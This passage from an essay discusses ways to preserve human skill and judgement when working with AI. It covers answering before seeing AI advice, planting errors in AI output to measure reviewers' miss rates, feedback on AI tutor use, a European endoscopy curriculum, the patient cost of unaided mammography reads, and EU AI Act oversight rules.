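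Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such techniques on online volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Depending on the design, people saw the advice only after giving their own answer, after a wait, or on request. Taken together, the designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than displays that simply gave a recommendation and an explanation. However, people most disliked the designs that helped most, so such a regime may be hard to sustain in a busy workplace.

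Answering first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

Radiologists tried this regime in breast screening in the 2000s, reading each mammogram before they saw the marks from computer-aided detection, with no measurable benefit. They may have read less carefully the first time because they knew the marks were coming. A hospital could discourage this by scoring the first answers. The main drawback of answering first is the extra time it takes, and no patient has to go without the AI.

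These experiments measured decisions made with AI, so they do not show whether answering first preserves unaided skill over months or years. There is some reason to expect it to, because studies of learning have found that people remember more when they produce an answer themselves than when they read one.

### Planted errors

Airport baggage screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. To keep screeners alert, airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it, and the airport records their detection rate.

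Planted images are meant to counter the prevalence effect. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. It is harder to establish whether planted images help working screeners find real weapons, because real weapons are too rare to measure the effect reliably and screeners also do other training. Screeners may also get better at recognising the planted images without getting better at spotting anything else.

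An employer could plant errors in an AI's output in the same way. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 outputs and the employer adds ten, the reviewer meets 11 errors instead of one. Because the employer knows where the ten planted errors are, it can also estimate what share of errors the reviewer misses, which is impossible from the AI's own errors alone. Ten are too few for a reliable estimate, but 10,000 outputs would include 100 planted errors. If the reviewer caught 60 of those, the estimated miss rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

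Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, studied 24 people running a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had not, though the training did not completely prevent insufficient checking.

Planted errors have to resemble the errors that matter, and the employer may not know what those look like. Defences that stopped known attacks on KataGo failed against new variations, and reviewers could likewise learn to catch only familiar kinds of planted errors. The employer also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it. Slipping old mammograms into the workload, as Evans and colleagues did, is safer than showing a false all-clear for a current patient.

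### Telling learners how they are using the AI

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left the AI available and tried to change how people used it. They recruited 720 adults in Britain online in August 2026 and analysed the results of 704. Participants practised on ten fraction problems, seeing the correct solution after each, and then solved six new ones without AI.

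Maier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups. One practised without AI, and the other four had a chat assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only on explicit request. One group had only the assistant. The feedback group also saw a short message after each problem, describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice about their understanding. The reward group earned points with no cash value. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 after asking for an intermediate result, and 1 after asking for the complete answer. The last group received both the messages and the points.

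| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the answer | Score in practice | Score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

No group clearly beat the people who had practised without AI. The feedback group scored two percentage points higher than they did, which could easily be chance, and Maier and colleagues describe the two groups as close. The restricted tutor in Turkey also only matched a textbook. The AI-only group scored three points below the no-AI group, which could also be chance, so there was no clear harm for the feedback to prevent.

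The positive finding comes from comparing the two groups that saw feedback, which averaged about 66 per cent, with the two AI groups that did not, which averaged about 60 per cent. The odds of a correct answer were 1.51 times as high with feedback, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.98 to 2.33, just includes no effect. The result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test only for an improvement. Part of the gap is due to the reward group's low score.

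Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. People who saw it were about as likely as the AI-only group to ask for at least one. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next answer too 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without feedback. The reward reduced overall use of the assistant but did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers.

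The feedback did not make people noticeably better at predicting their scores or at knowing which of their answers were right. Participants never had to judge whether the AI was correct, so the experiment did not measure evaluative skill. The final test also came immediately after a single session.

The assistant's default behaviour may have mattered more than the messages. Fewer than 40 per cent of the AI-only group ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61 per cent of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment said they mainly wanted answers. Both measures are easy to adopt, since software can write the messages and people can still get a full answer when they need one.

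### The European endoscopy curriculum

In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for doctors who use AI, written by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* reports that there were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence, so the team put six statements to an anonymous vote of specialists. Each statement needed 80 per cent agreement, and all six passed in the first round.

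| Stage | Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before adopting AI | Doctors need basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Before adopting AI | They need a basic understanding of AI | 90% |
| Before adopting AI | Courses should include practice with approved systems | 99% |
| Training | Doctors should know about biases such as trusting AI too much or too little | 93% |
| Training | They should learn not to rely exclusively on AI | 97% |
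| Use | Clinics should monitor measures such as adenoma detection before, during and after AI is introduced | 92% |

On monitoring, Mori and colleagues say that clinics might need a period without AI to see its effect on doctors' own ability, and could withdraw the system if it did harm. A clinic that recorded only its overall detection rate could miss a decline in doctors' unaided skill, because the AI might make up for it.

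Most of the training covers knowledge of AI and its risks. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, has tested training in how to work with AI. Knowing about a bias may not be enough to overcome it, since wrong suggestions still misled physicians who had taken a course on AI. None of the six statements requires practice without AI, and the society does not recommend when trainees should start using it.

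In *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026) suggest using simulated cases in which the AI and the doctor disagree, to show when doctors trust the AI too much or too little. They would rather teach trainees to work with AI than withhold it, and compare it to the scope guide, a navigation aid for steering the endoscope. Trainees learn to combine the guide's picture with what they see and feel, and can adapt when the guide is unavailable.

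Tsim and colleagues propose deciding task by task how trainees use AI. Their framework sorts a trainee's work into tasks the AI does, tasks it helps with, tasks that combine its abilities with established expertise, and tasks the trainee should learn from a human expert without AI. This is more precise than a general ban or permission, but no trial has tested it. It also gives the AI tasks whose results the trainee cannot yet check, so someone else has to supervise those.

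### Whether doing the task keeps judgement sharp

Proposals for practice without AI assume that people who can still do the work will also judge it well. The best support is the Trio experiment, in which programmers who had worked without AI were better at finding errors afterwards. But they were learning something new, not maintaining a skill they already had. Experienced radiologists also resist wrong advice better than novices, although their experience includes much more than reading scans unaided. In centaur chess, by contrast, where people play with the help of an engine, those who were stronger players on their own were no better at winning.

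There is even less evidence that practice in judging helps people do the task. Chess players who review their games with an engine practise something close to judging, but the apparent benefit to their play disappeared once researchers accounted for motivation. Planting errors in an AI's marks might teach radiologists to distrust the marks without making them better at finding cancers themselves.

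No study seems to have trained professionals in one of these abilities over a long period and then tested them on the other. Researchers could assign some radiologists to read old mammograms unaided for an hour a month and others to look for planted AI errors, then test both groups on both tasks. Until someone does this, the safest course is to practise whichever ability the job requires.

### The cost of one unaided case in ten

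The Swedish mammography trial, in which AI raised the share of cancers detected by 6.7 percentage points, makes it possible to estimate what AI-off practice would cost patients. If radiologists read one case in ten without AI, the number of additional cancers they would miss out of every 100 is:

0.10 × 6.7 = 0.67

That is about 0.7 per 100 cancers, or roughly one more missed cancer for every 19,000 women screened if 8 in 1,000 of them have cancer.

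The estimate assumes that the unaided cases are a random sample, that two radiologists read each one, and that they do as well as the trial's comparison group. If years of using AI had lowered their unaided sensitivity by 5 percentage points, the number of additional missed cancers would rise to about 1.2 per 100. The harm to patients may be smaller than either figure, because doctors would find some of the missed cancers later and still treat them successfully. AI cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, so returning a tenth of cases to two unaided readers would also increase the remaining workload by about 8 per cent.

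Practice could make up for the additional misses it causes if it made radiologists better at reading with AI. Their sensitivity on the other nine tenths of cases would have to rise by only 0.74 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether practice would raise it that much.

The women in the unaided tenth would bear the whole risk, while most of the benefit would go to later patients. Choosing them at random would at least spread the risk evenly, and there is a good case for asking their consent. Using only women whom the AI rates as low risk would cause fewer misses but leave radiologists with hardly any cancers to find. Having radiologists answer before seeing the AI's marks avoids the problem, because every woman still gets the AI, but the employer has to pay for longer reading times.

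Simulated cases also avoid putting patients at risk and can provide more concentrated practice. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 500 of them unaided, would see about four cancers in the unaided group. A test set of 100 old mammograms could include 50 with cancer, and the correct answers would all be known. But people search differently when cancer is common and they know someone will mark their work. Test sets may therefore preserve the ability to recognise a cancer without preserving the habit of searching carefully when cancer is unlikely. Mixing old cases into the ordinary workload would exercise both.

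### What the law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

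These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules without changing either article. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the 2027 date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* includes medical devices among the products with the later date, so the rules will probably not apply to much hospital AI until 2028.

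The same regulation also weakened a more general duty. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy, but the European Union does not require them to guarantee a particular level. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German regulator, confirms that organisations need no certificates or standard courses. Even before the change, the European Commission had advised that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew about AI. Someone could also have a high level of AI literacy without being able to read a mammogram.

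Neither the oversight articles nor the literacy duty sets a test of how well people work without AI or judge its output. An organisation could appoint a qualified radiologist as overseer and never check whether that radiologist still notices the AI's mistakes.

Some professions have older rules that go further. Pilots' simulator checks test unaided skill, and airport screeners take tests in recognising threats on X-ray images. American radiologists must interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years, but this doesn't test their accuracy. Britain's screening programme has its readers assess sets of difficult test cases, which comes closer to measuring skill. None of these rules was written to test whether someone can catch an AI's errors. Even in aviation, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2016 that the FAA had no adequate process for assessing how well pilots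 monitor automation or fly by hand.

### The case for letting skills go

Practice without AI takes time that people could spend on something else. Van de Sande and colleagues, who recommend AI-off sessions, also argue that shifting doctors' attention to work the AI cannot do is not harmful in itself. If the AI is reliable and somebody would notice when it fails, making doctors practice working without it could leave patients worse off.

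The mammography figures support this argument where the only purpose of practice is to prepare radiologists for times when the AI is unavailable. If the AI is out of service for 1 per cent of cases, and regular practice keeps radiologists' sensitivity on those cases 10 percentage points higher, practice would catch an extra 0.1 cancers per 100 cancers. Reading one case in ten without the AI would miss about 0.7 more. A hospital would do better to buy a backup system or postpone the readings for a day.

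Practice is easier to justify if it helps people catch errors while the AI is running, since that could benefit every case the AI handles. But as Bainbridge pointed out, even people who keep all their skills may be unable to supervise a system far better than they are. An employer might gain more from formal proofs, AI critics or better measurement of results than from maintaining everyone's skills.

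Giving up a skill entirely is harder to reverse than cutting back on practice. A hospital can restart practice sessions without AI next year, but once the last readers who are good at working without AI have retired, it has nobody to teach new ones or to notice when the AI starts missing a new kind of case. This is a reason to keep some people in practice, though not necessarily everyone.

Suppose 30 radiologists each do 5,000 readings a year, and the hospital sets aside a tenth of the total for unaided work. If all 30 share this work equally, each gets 500 unaided readings, including about four cancers. If six radiologists do all of it, each gets 2,500, including about 20 cancers. The other 24 would probably lose some of their unaided skill and would have to refer doubtful cases to the six. They would still need enough evaluative skill to recognise doubtful cases, which the hospital could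 test with planted errors.
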